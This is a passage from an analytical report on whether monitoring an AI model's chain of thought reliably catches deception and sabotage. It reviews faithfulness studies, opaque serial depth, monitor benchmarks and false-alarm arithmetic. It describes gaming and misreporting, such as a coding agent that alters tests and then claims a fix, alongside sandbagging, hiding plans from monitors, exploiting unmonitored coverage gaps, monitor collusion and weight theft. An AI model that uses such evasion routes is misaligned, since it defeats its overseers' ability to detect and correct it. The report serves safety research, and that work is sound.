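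Their objection to premise 2, which sets out the abilities that severe harm requires, is more fundamental. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, so a model would need comparable skill. Barrett and colleagues call this an intuitive analogy and offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, somebody had access to a sensitive system and the usual checks failed, without any concealment.

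The CrowdStrike case is stronger than the Knight Capital case, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the billion dollars that the reviewers use as a threshold for severe economic harm. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns a model that intends harm and must avoid suspicion. Still, an intentional fault could look just like an accidental one. A model that only had to get one bad change past a tired reviewer might need far less stealth than premise 2 assumes. If so, a developer waiting for top human-level scores would turn the monitor on too late.

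Premise 1, that the developer oversees the model about as well as it oversees its staff, also gets weaker with scale. Barrett and colleagues note that AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people have time to review. DeepMind says its argument covers "internal deployment" but doesn't say whether that means deployment to its own researchers or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

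Developers are also working to improve some of the abilities that the inability argument says models lack. A model needs situational awareness to be a useful agent, and it needs planning and a grasp of what other people know for many kinds of honest work. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the immediate successors of the models it tested, within about four months. OpenAI researchers write that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable, and that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies*, which examined what models are inclined to do, reports that Gemini correctly recognised some scenarios as evaluations and that Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5.

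A developer worried about sandbagging would naturally look for it in the model's chain of thought. The two arguments would then be less separate than they appear, because the evidence that a model can't deceive would already depend partly on the model writing down its reasoning.

### Five conditions, plus coverage

Davies and Bearman, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, break the argument for monitoring into a chain of five conditions. The table also includes coverage, the share of the model's activity that the monitor reads, which they treat as out of scope.

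| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model does the important reasoning in its internal states |
| 2. People can read it | The text drifts away from ordinary language |
| 3. It is faithful | The text justifies an answer the model had already reached, or it omits or conceals the reasoning that mattered |
| 4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or the model's excuses persuade it |
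| 5. It adds value over action-only monitoring | The chain of thought is too poor to help, or action-only monitoring has caught up |
| Coverage | Nobody ran the monitor on the activity that mattered |

The order of the five conditions matters because when an early one fails, meeting the later ones doesn't help. If a model can plan a theft of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without writing anything, how well the monitor reads makes no difference. Davies and Bearman add that one failure can show up in several measurements at once, and that monitoring then first went wrong at the earliest broken condition. They don't claim the list is complete, but every failure they found in the literature breaks at least one of the five.

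Condition 2 is the easiest to check, since anyone can see when a text is unreadable. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's output. High scores like these are necessary, but they are little evidence that the harder conditions hold, because a model could write clearly about everything except the consideration that decided its action.

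The five-part chain and DeepMind's own argument differ on condition 3, faithfulness. Davies and Bearman require the text to match the computation the model performed. DeepMind's researchers say their argument doesn't need this, because the dangerous reasoning only has to appear in a form a monitor can detect. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, DeepMind's alignment team concedes that the chain of thought is often unfaithful, but says this tends to happen on easy tasks that the model could do without writing out its reasoning. On hard tasks the model needs the text to get the answer right, so the text should be informative.

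DeepMind's weaker requirement seems to be the right one for a safeguard, as the invoice example suggested. But it makes condition 1 more important, because it gives no reassurance about harmful acts that are easy for a model, and more acts become easy as models improve.

Condition 4 depends partly on the choice of monitor. A small model may not follow the reasoning of a much more capable one, and a capable monitor could collude with the model it watches. A monitor may also accept a model's explanation of why its conduct was permissible, even when the model isn't trying to mislead it. Davies and Bearman treat the detection rate as the final test because a model can do well on the measures of text quality and still go undetected.

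Unlike the other conditions, Condition 5 can fail without making anyone less safe. This happens if action-only monitoring becomes just as good as monitoring the chain of thought, which also gives the developer less reason to accept trade-offs to keep reasoning readable. But if the condition fails because the chain of thought has become uninformative, the developer has lost a safeguard.

Incomplete coverage has caused a serious failure. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had it been running. The percentage of sessions monitored can also mislead, because a company that monitors 95% of them but leaves out experimental training runs may have left out most of the danger. A model with enough situational awareness might also work out where it isn't monitored and misbehave only there, so incomplete coverage can be less useful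 against the capable models that make monitoring necessary.

An alarm also has to reach someone who will act on it. Barrett and colleagues list several familiar ways human oversight fails, including alert fatigue, time pressure and automation bias, which is the habit of trusting a machine's judgement over one's own.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a model has the abilities it would need to deceive its overseers, and it attempts something seriously harmful. Assume that conditions 1 to 4 and coverage each have a 95% chance of holding for that attempt, and that they are independent. (Condition 5 has no place here because it compares two monitors and isn't a step in catching anything.) The chance that the monitor catches the attempt is then:

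0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Almost a quarter of attempts get through, although each part looks reliable on its own. Catching 95% of attempts would require every part to work about 99% of the time.

If one part falls to 0.60 and the others stay where they are, the result is:

0.95⁴ × 0.60 ≈ 0.49

If a model needs no written reasoning for 40% of harmful tasks, the developer can't make up for this by improving the other parts of the safeguard. Even if they were perfect, the total protection would be 0.60. Failing to monitor 40% of harmful sessions would reduce protection by the same amount, although the developer could fix that problem much faster.

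The calculation shows how the parts combine, but its figures are invented, and developers don't have the data to replace them with measured ones. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about a sabotage risk report, warns that people in AI safety use the term "safety case" loosely, whereas people in related fields base their assessments on decades of experience with frequency statistics. Fortunately, there is no comparable record of AI models attempting severe harm.

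### What happens when the parts fail together

The conditions are probably not independent, because one change to a model can affect several of them. A model that reasons more internally needs its chain of thought less, so it may also leave more out, and the monitor has less to find. Greater general ability could have a similar effect. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra both could do many more tasks without any chain of thought and had substantially more control over the chain of thought it wrote.

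For a single attempt, this kind of correlation is less damaging than it sounds. If five parts each hold 95% of the time, the monitor catches between 75% of attempts, when no two parts fail on the same attempt, and 95%, when all five always fail together. If the parts fail independently, it catches 77%, which is close to the bottom of that range, so a developer whose individual figures were right would have little reason to fear that 77% was too optimistic.

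The individual figures could all be wrong for the same reason, because a developer estimates each one by testing the model. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, every estimate will be too high, and comparing the estimates won't reveal the error.

The monitor's failures can also be correlated across attempts. If it misses 23% of attempts at random, a model that tries ten times will almost certainly be caught at least once, which may be enough for the developer to shut it down. But if the monitor misses an attempt because the model no longer needs to write down that kind of plan, it will miss the other nine for the same reason. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and the monitor could miss the same kind of plan in all of them.

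Correlation does the most harm when a developer relies on a backup monitor. Suppose an action-only monitor runs alongside the chain-of-thought monitor and catches 60% of attempts by itself.

| Chain-of-thought monitor catches | Both together, if their misses are unrelated | Both together, if their misses overlap as far as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 91% | 77% |
| 49% | 80% | 60% |

In the top row, the backup closes more than half of the gap if its misses are unrelated to the first monitor's, and adds nothing if it catches only what the first monitor already catches. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer's list of safeguards until the developer shows how often those safeguards fail on the same cases.

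### One layer among several, or the layer the others depend on?

The developers' documents support two readings of the commitment. Chain-of-thought monitoring could be an extra layer whose loss would make a model somewhat less safe, or the rest of the safety argument could depend on it.

Anthropic's documents support the layered reading best. The company's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) argues that its model Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage because it was unreliable on highly complex tasks, was weak at deception on complex tasks, and lacked consistent dangerous goals. The report uses monitoring as part of its evidence for the claim about goals. OpenAI also describes its protections as layers, and the current version of DeepMind's framework gives chain-of-thought monitoring only as an example.

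DeepMind's thresholds for AI research ability also fit this reading. They require a safety case but don't specify what it should be based on. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that models at those levels bring misalignment risks because developers are likely to build them into their own research. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called using these thresholds a more mature approach to managing misalignment risk than the one based on stealth and situational awareness.

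The strongest evidence for the other reading is DeepMind's February 2025 framework, which offered only the inability and monitoring arguments. DeepMind downgraded the monitor to an illustrative example that September, but two months later its Gemini 3 Pro report described reading a model's thoughts as "a central aspect of the mitigation approach outlined in the FSF" (the Frontier Safety Framework). The company's safety staff seem to have kept treating the monitor as more than an example.

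Anthropic's report also shows why making several claims isn't enough. After each of its three claims, Anthropic asks whether deception could significantly distort its assessment. The question applies to all three because a sufficiently deceptive model could hide its skill at complex tasks, its skill at deception and its goals. If evaluators mainly rule this out by reading the model's reasoning, all three claims depend on that reasoning. The same risk appears in the Gemini tests of scheming tendencies, where testers looked for scheming-related reasoning, among other things. A model that schemed as often but stopped writing about it would look better on that measure.

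Some safeguards work the same way whatever an agent writes in its chain of thought, such as a sandbox that cuts it off from the internet or limits on which systems it can reach. But restricting an agent's access also makes it less useful. As a company lets its agents do more, it has to rely more on knowing what they are doing.

The claim that chain-of-thought monitoring is just one layer of protection is therefore believable for a tightly confined model, but much less so for one that runs experiments on a company's training systems overnight. A developer could test this claim on its own models by withholding the chain of thought and measuring how well its other safeguards work. The three leading developers already publish such comparisons for their monitors. To support the claim, they would have to make the same comparison for their alignment audits and sandbagging checks.

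## Why would a hidden plan show up in written reasoning?

A model planning to deceive its overseers has an obvious reason to leave the plan out of its CoT. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect it there anyway. The first is necessity, meaning that a model can't complete some tasks without writing out intermediate steps. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write down what they are working on even when they don't need to. Only necessity offers much assurance against a model that would hide its plan if it could, and later work has narrowed the range of plans to which necessity applies.

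### Necessity: the route information has to take

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. To produce one token, a transformer does the following.

1. The text so far enters the bottom layer as lists of numbers, one list per token.
2. Each layer combines the results of the layer below, for the current token and all earlier ones, and passes its own results up.
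3. The top layer's results determine the next token.
4. That token joins the text and enters the bottom layer on the next round.

Information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. If the top layer computes something, a lower layer can use it only through the token in step 4.

Suppose each step of a plan depends on the one before it and takes ten of a model's 60 layers. The model can do six steps in its activations, but it then has to pass the result through the text to do the seventh. Independent steps don't face this limit, because a transformer can do a vast number of them in parallel.

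Korbak and colleagues derive from this what they call the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its CoT as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture. They expect the second to hold because a model first learns to predict human writing during training, so it tends to use words roughly as people do. They accept that a model could come to use words in ways nobody else can decode, and that a CoT could contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, even on a hard task.

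### How much reasoning fits between two tokens?

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the first part using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret. They break the model's calculations into simple operations with at most two inputs each, then count the operations along the longest path. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three because four pairs can be added at once, then two, then one.

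For Gemma 3, a family of Google models with published weights, the calculated upper bounds on the length of a hidden computation are 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the larger bound. An operation here is a small step such as a single addition, so these figures aren't counts of thoughts. The bounds rule out longer hidden computations, but they don't show how much useful reasoning a model can do within them.

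Complexity theory gives some reason to think that planning runs into this kind of limit. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve certain problems, including a standard mathematical form of planning. But these results are about how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so we can't use them to tell whether a particular act of sabotage is too long to plan without written reasoning.

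The limit also depends on the architecture.

| Design | What carries results forward | Longest hidden computation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Only tokens return results to the bottom layer | Grows with the number of layers, and slowly with text length |
| Recurrent network | An internal state passes from each token to the next | Grows in proportion to text length |
| Latent chain of thought | Activations re-enter the model in place of tokens | Layers multiplied by the number of latent steps |
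| Opaque long-term memory | The model stores activations and reads them back later | No fixed limit |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer. With L layers, d numbers per token in each layer and a text of S tokens, the depth is about

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. For an invented model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running the whole stack twice before each token would double that to 10,320. Letting the model take 1,000 latent steps would raise it to 5.16 million.

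Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and found that depth has grown only slowly in recent years. They count operations a little differently from DeepMind, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Developers have mostly made models reason for longer by having them write more.

Closed models are harder to assess. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times deeper than the models just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4. They consider added depth a plausible contributor to Astra's lower monitorability, but the cause is unclear. They equate a doubling of depth to years of ordinary scaling, so even that increase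 would matter.

A model's measured depth depends on which text is counted as readable, so it can't establish whether the text is readable. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates the model's depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable. If they don't, its depth is up to about 48 times as large, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes. By convention, Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model learned it from human-understandable material, even if later training garbles it. Their measure therefore covers only the architectural half of the necessity argument, and whether the text is readable has to be tested directly.

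Training can also teach a model to do in one pass through its layers what used to take several written steps, so what it can do without a CoT may grow even while its architecture stays the same.

### Propensity: writing more than the task requires

Reasoning models have been surprisingly open about misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues collect examples of models that wrote things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" and then did so. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the same argument, Korbak adds that models often fail to keep information out of their chain of thought even when instructed to.

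The coding agent in the invoice example probably showed propensity. Changing one expected value in a test takes almost no reasoning, so the agent didn't need to write out its plan to change the value and then claim a repair. A monitor that caught the plan would have depended on the agent's habit of writing down its plans.

A model's habit of writing out its reasoning can change. Korbak and colleagues mention that a model might learn that someone reads its reasoning, or that a penalty on long CoTs might lead it to skip steps. They also say nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their propensity to do so. A developer whose monitor has a good record of catching cheating therefore can't assume it would keep working if the model's habits changed.

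### Explanations that left out the cause

The best-known evidence against taking a CoT at face value predates reasoning models. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts for a set of difficult reasoning tasks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two kinds: patterns in the positions of the correct answers, and answers attributed to an authority. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons in their explanations and, according to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, never mentioned the feature responsible.

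Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in a similar way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its CoT acknowledged the hint. They used six types of hint, including a statement that a Stanford professor favoured option A and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

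Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on outcomes improved disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

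Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the scoring method, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keywords can't distinguish a passing mention from an admission of influence, but the gap suggests that the CoT gives a monitor more information than the answer alone.

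It is unclear how well these rates carry over to misbehaviour. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also disputes the measure, arguing that a CoT can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

### The reply: those tasks were too easy

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind responded to this evidence in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). A model can adopt a professor's suggested answer without any written reasoning, so its CoT may be a rationalisation of an answer it has already chosen. If the model needs the CoT to reach the answer, the text is part of the computation, and Emmons et al. argue that this makes it monitorable.

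Researchers gave models tasks they could do well only by using a chain of thought, and looked for cases where a model succeeded while keeping a monitor from noticing what it was doing. The models struggled to do both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this as evidence that the reasoning was interpretable, but expect that a model trained specifically to hide its reasoning would eventually manage to do so.

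METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the same idea on hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR first repeated three of Anthropic's hint types and found that every model it tested could understand those hints without a CoT. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue hid the answer in an email exchange about a brainteaser, so the model had to solve the brainteaser to use the clue. The questions were maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, with no answer options to guess from. A correct answer therefore meant the model had almost certainly used the clue.

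Among 21,272 runs where the model needed its chain of thought to understand the clue, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its reasoning nor mentioned the clue. Those three may have been labelling errors.

This very low figure depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A CoT counts as faithful if it shows every major step in working out the clue, even if the model lies about where the clue came from. In METR's example, a model claims to have seen the numbers in a dream and then writes out the full calculation. When METR counted a CoT as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, models did not reliably do so, even for difficult clues. The relaxed definition is more relevant to a safeguard. A second model that read the CoTs could usually tell when the first had used a clue, even an easy one.

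METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get enough data. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The researchers worried that pushing a model to use a clue might also make it more likely to mention the clue.

### Necessary for the answer, but silent about the influence

In their reply, Emmons and colleagues treat a CoT as either necessary or unnecessary. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) object in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need its CoT for the task but not for what the monitor is meant to detect. They distinguish four levels, which the invoice agent can illustrate.

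| Level | What the model needs its CoT for | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The job is small, and the agent could change the test without writing anything |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The agent reasons through forty files before concluding that it can't fix the bug; changing the test is then easy |
| 2 | Processing the monitored behaviour, perhaps only diffusely | A pull towards passing the tests tilts many small judgements, but no passage is about cheating |
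| 3.m | At least m consecutive passes devoted mainly to the monitored behaviour | The agent has to work out a complicated cheat that holds together across all forty files |

Each forward pass produces one token, so Level 3.m requires a passage of at least m tokens in which the model is mainly working on the cheat.

The researchers tested Levels 1 and 2 on harmless tasks, including diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They kept cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a CoT. Then they removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and compared the results over many attempts. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20% of the correct answers. If far fewer than 20% of the CoTs use the fact in their reasoning, some CoTs omit an influence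 on the answer.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and another entry in the record, "query on thyroxine", influenced at least 24%. In its CoTs, the model almost never gave either fact a role in reaching the answer. This can't be because the model worked out its answers in advance, since it couldn't have reached them without the CoT.

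To test Level 2, Bürger and colleagues let the model reason without the fact and froze its reasoning once it settled on an answer. They then inserted the fact and made the model answer at once. The fact then had only about 7% of its usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of its influence had therefore worked through the reasoning, without appearing in the text.

Rationalisation may not explain all the older failures either. On hint questions, two of the smaller models sometimes needed a chain of thought to reach the hinted answer and still didn't disclose the hint.

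The experiment is better evidence about biases than about schemes, because a patient's sex isn't a plan. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the patient's sex may have changed which laboratory values the model treated as normal, and a doctor might make the same adjustment without mentioning it. They also tested no model larger than 31 billion parameters, and their score penalises only omissions, so a model that cited every fact would get a perfect score. But some dangerous behaviour could look like a bias. For example, a model reviewing code might be slightly too lenient towards code written by copies of itself, without ever mentioning it in its reasoning.

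Bürger and colleagues expect the CoT to become monitorable when m is large enough, provided that the CoT stays legible, the model has little control over it and training puts no direct pressure on it. They think Emmons and colleagues were very likely testing at this level, which would reconcile the two sets of results. Bürger and colleagues didn't test the prediction themselves.

### When the monitor misjudges what it reads

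A plan can also be present in the written reasoning and go unnoticed. Besides faithfulness and monitorability, Li and colleagues distinguish visibility (whether the reasoning is available) and localizability (whether researchers can isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour).

In a case study on security flaws, the panel of AI judges labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, across three models. One analysis claimed that a special character marking the end of a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The argument was coherent but wrong, because all the functions involved stop at that same character. The judges accepted it unanimously, while two human reviewers rejected it. The humans had the same material as the judges and agreed with each other moderately well, so missing information alone doesn't explain the panel's poor performance.

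This is a problem for the claim that an automated monitor can judge a CoT about as well as a person can. It applies most directly to technical errors, which may be harder to recognise than a stated intention to deceive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger judges would probably do better. But a monitor would face much the same difficulty if a model justified sabotage with a subtle technical mistake.

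In the authority-hint study, the monitor classified all 22 cases correctly, and 73% of the CoTs mentioned the authority. But the final answers alone were enough to classify the cases, so the perfect score doesn't show that the CoT helped the monitor or that it described how the hint had worked.

### Which plans still have to pass through the text?

A transformer has to put some of its reasoning in the CoT when the deception itself takes a long run of dependent steps and the model has no hidden channel for feeding the results of earlier steps into later ones. The necessity argument holds in this form, which is narrower than the claim that difficult tasks require written reasoning. A competent monitor then has a good chance of noticing the plan if the words keep their ordinary meaning. METR's hard clues and the tests by Emmons and colleagues support this, though both used stand-ins for dangerous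 behaviour.

Nobody knows how long the run has to be. Bürger and colleagues don't give a value for m, and opaque serial depth is measured in arithmetic operations, which don't translate into steps of a plan. A developer can only remove a particular model's CoT and test which parts of a harmful task it can still do. The result will change as models get better at reasoning without writing.

An agent trying to steal its own weights over several days would have to find out what is being watched, choose a route, keep its cover story consistent with the logs, and change course when something goes wrong. The surviving argument applies well to a plan like this. The agent would carry parts of the plan between sessions in notes, files and messages, so the monitor would have to read those as well as the CoT.

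The argument offers little reassurance about an agent that recognises a flaw in a colleague's code and approves the code anyway, or that knows the answer to a test question and picks another. It also doesn't help much when the honest part of a job is hard and the harmful part is easy. An agent might write thousands of words of reasoning about a training system but need almost none to leave one safety check weaker than it should be.

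Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that has to avoid detection, probably require extended reasoning. They treat this as an open question and expect more exceptions as people start to routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. An agent that already has permission to change a critical system may be able to cause severe harm with one bad edit, like the faulty CrowdStrike update.

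## How well do monitors catch misbehaviour in practice?

In tests, monitors that read a model's CoT generally catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only its actions. Whether they catch enough depends on how rare the misbehaviour is, how many false alarms people can review, and whether the monitor is running at all. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI wasn't running its CoT monitor on them.

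### OpenAI's test suite

The broadest set of tests comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated. The suite has 13 evaluations of three types, across 24 environments.

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something that should affect the model's behaviour, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to tell whether the change made a difference.
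- **Process.** The task has only a few workable solutions, and the monitor has to say which one the model used.
- **Outcome-property.** Researchers check the finished work for a property such as cheating, and the monitor has to say whether the property is there.

Outcome-property tests most resemble real monitoring, but a monitor can sometimes pass them by judging the result and ignoring the reasoning. Intervention tests give better evidence about what caused the behaviour, but only for causes that researchers can insert themselves.

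Guan and colleagues scored a range of frontier models by g-mean² (true positive rate × true negative rate) and found most of them fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In practical settings, monitoring the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone. Their evaluation suite also identified simple models that the researchers had trained to obscure their reasoning, a risk that Baker and colleagues had documented in March 2025.

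Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and does the task equally well, but the developer then pays more for computing.

Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent did better when it had more computing time, and that the extra time helped more if the monitor could see the agent's chain of thought. This is encouraging for developers who can't afford to have one frontier model read everything another one writes. They also improved detection by asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its replies.

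According to a critique on LessWrong, this is the most comprehensive suite of its kind, but it is still unclear how far CoT monitors can be relied on to catch everything that matters. One reason for doubt is that scores depend on the set-up. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes two other projects that found this. *MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for CoT monitorability, inserts cues that point to an answer. Consistent with the necessity argument, monitorability was lower when a cue mainly affected the final response than when a further condition also shaped the reasoning that led to it.

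Algaba, Carlon and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reasoning trace helps a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's strength and with whether the reader could see the original prompt. A developer's result for how much CoT access helps its monitor is therefore specific to that monitor and the inputs it was given.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish detection results, but Davies and Bearman found no standard benchmark or configuration that would let outsiders compare them. They want developers to state how the tested monitor differs from the one used in production, because a good score for the tested monitor may be weak evidence of how well the production monitor works.

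### Can a monitor check an argument?

Many evaluations give the monitor a trusted reference answer, which a monitor in deployment usually won't have. Yeadon and colleagues asked whether having the answer makes monitors look better at checking reasoning than they are.

One study used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution to every question in numbered steps. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models debated the labels for all 237. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

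The group of 24 is the most relevant to oversight. A coding agent that cheats to pass its tests also produces an acceptable result by a bad method, and a monitor that checks only results will miss the cheating.

Eight models served as monitors. The table shows how they performed without the reference answer. Its last column applies Guan and colleagues' metric to the study's figures.

| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | g-mean² |
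|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 (low thinking) | 39% | 10% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 26% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.08 |

Only two of the eight monitors did much better than guessing, and even Fable 5 missed more than a quarter of the flawed solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest recall (true positive rate), but it caught almost every error because it flagged almost everything.

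The researchers then gave the monitors the correct answer, labelled as correct, and warned them that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, rose from 0.637 to 0.796 across the panel. The gain in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, where recall rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, recall fell by 8 points. With so few cases, the drop could be noise (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3), but there is no sign of improvement.

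The overall figure can be misleading. A program that ignored the reasoning and flagged a solution only when its final answer was wrong would catch all 83 wrong answers, miss all 24 hidden errors and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, higher than the panel's average.

In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues kept the solutions unchanged but told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was the correct one. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions when given no answer, but only 19% when given the wrong one. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had earlier identified the exact step that was wrong, it now passed the solution.

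When the researchers paired sound solutions with a false "correct" answer, monitors also flagged them 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor located the error at a step in the middle of the argument. These monitors were making up errors to explain the mismatch between the solution and the supplied answer, so a specific-sounding explanation from a monitor isn't strong evidence that it found a real problem.

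A deployed monitor has no answer key, but passing tests may serve the same role. In the invoice example, the tests pass after the agent has tampered with them. A monitor that sees them pass might judge the agent's reasoning less strictly, as the monitors in the study did when an answer matched the key. The study didn't test this, but it seems worth testing.

A monitor meant to stop a harmful action has to judge the reasoning before it reaches a conclusion, which also makes the job harder. When the monitors saw one step at a time, they identified the exact false step in 20% of the flawed solutions, compared with 26% when they saw the whole solution. Balanced accuracy also fell, to 0.614. Part of this drop comes from the set-up, since a monitor that makes a separate decision at each step has more chances to raise a false alarm.

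The study is better evidence about misbehaviour that looks like a technical error, and about how researchers should test monitors, than about how often monitors detect sabotage. The errors were honest mistakes in physics, and the flaw undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24 hidden-error cases. On request, the models also wrote the solutions as worked answers, which may be tidier than a raw CoT. It is probably easier to recognise "they probably won't check" as a bad sign than to spot a wrong assumption about Kaluza-Klein eigenvalues.

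*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine harder tasks in which the CoT leaves out or misrepresents what drove a model's behaviour. Frontier models used as monitors, even with optimised prompts, often did no better than chance. Neither did human reviewers, so replacing the automated monitor with a person wouldn't always help. The researchers chose these tasks because reading the CoT works poorly on them, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

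### One million runs

Suppose a company runs an agent one million times and 100 of those runs are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of them. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate, which is the share of the 999,900 harmless runs that the monitor flags.

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100 |
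| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 47% |
| Human review at ten minutes per alarm | about 1,680 hours | about 32 hours |

With the 1% monitor, about one in 112 alarms is real. Reviewing them all would take 42 people a full week, and they would probably read less carefully as the week went on. With the 0.01% monitor, one person could do all the reviewing in less than a week, and almost half the alarms would be real.

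Yet the usual scores barely differ between the two monitors. The first has a g-mean² of 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 and the second has 0.90 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.900, a gap of less than one hundredth despite a fiftyfold difference in the work. Researchers can still use the metric to compare how monitorable different models are, but a developer can't use it to decide whether a monitor is fit to watch a million runs.

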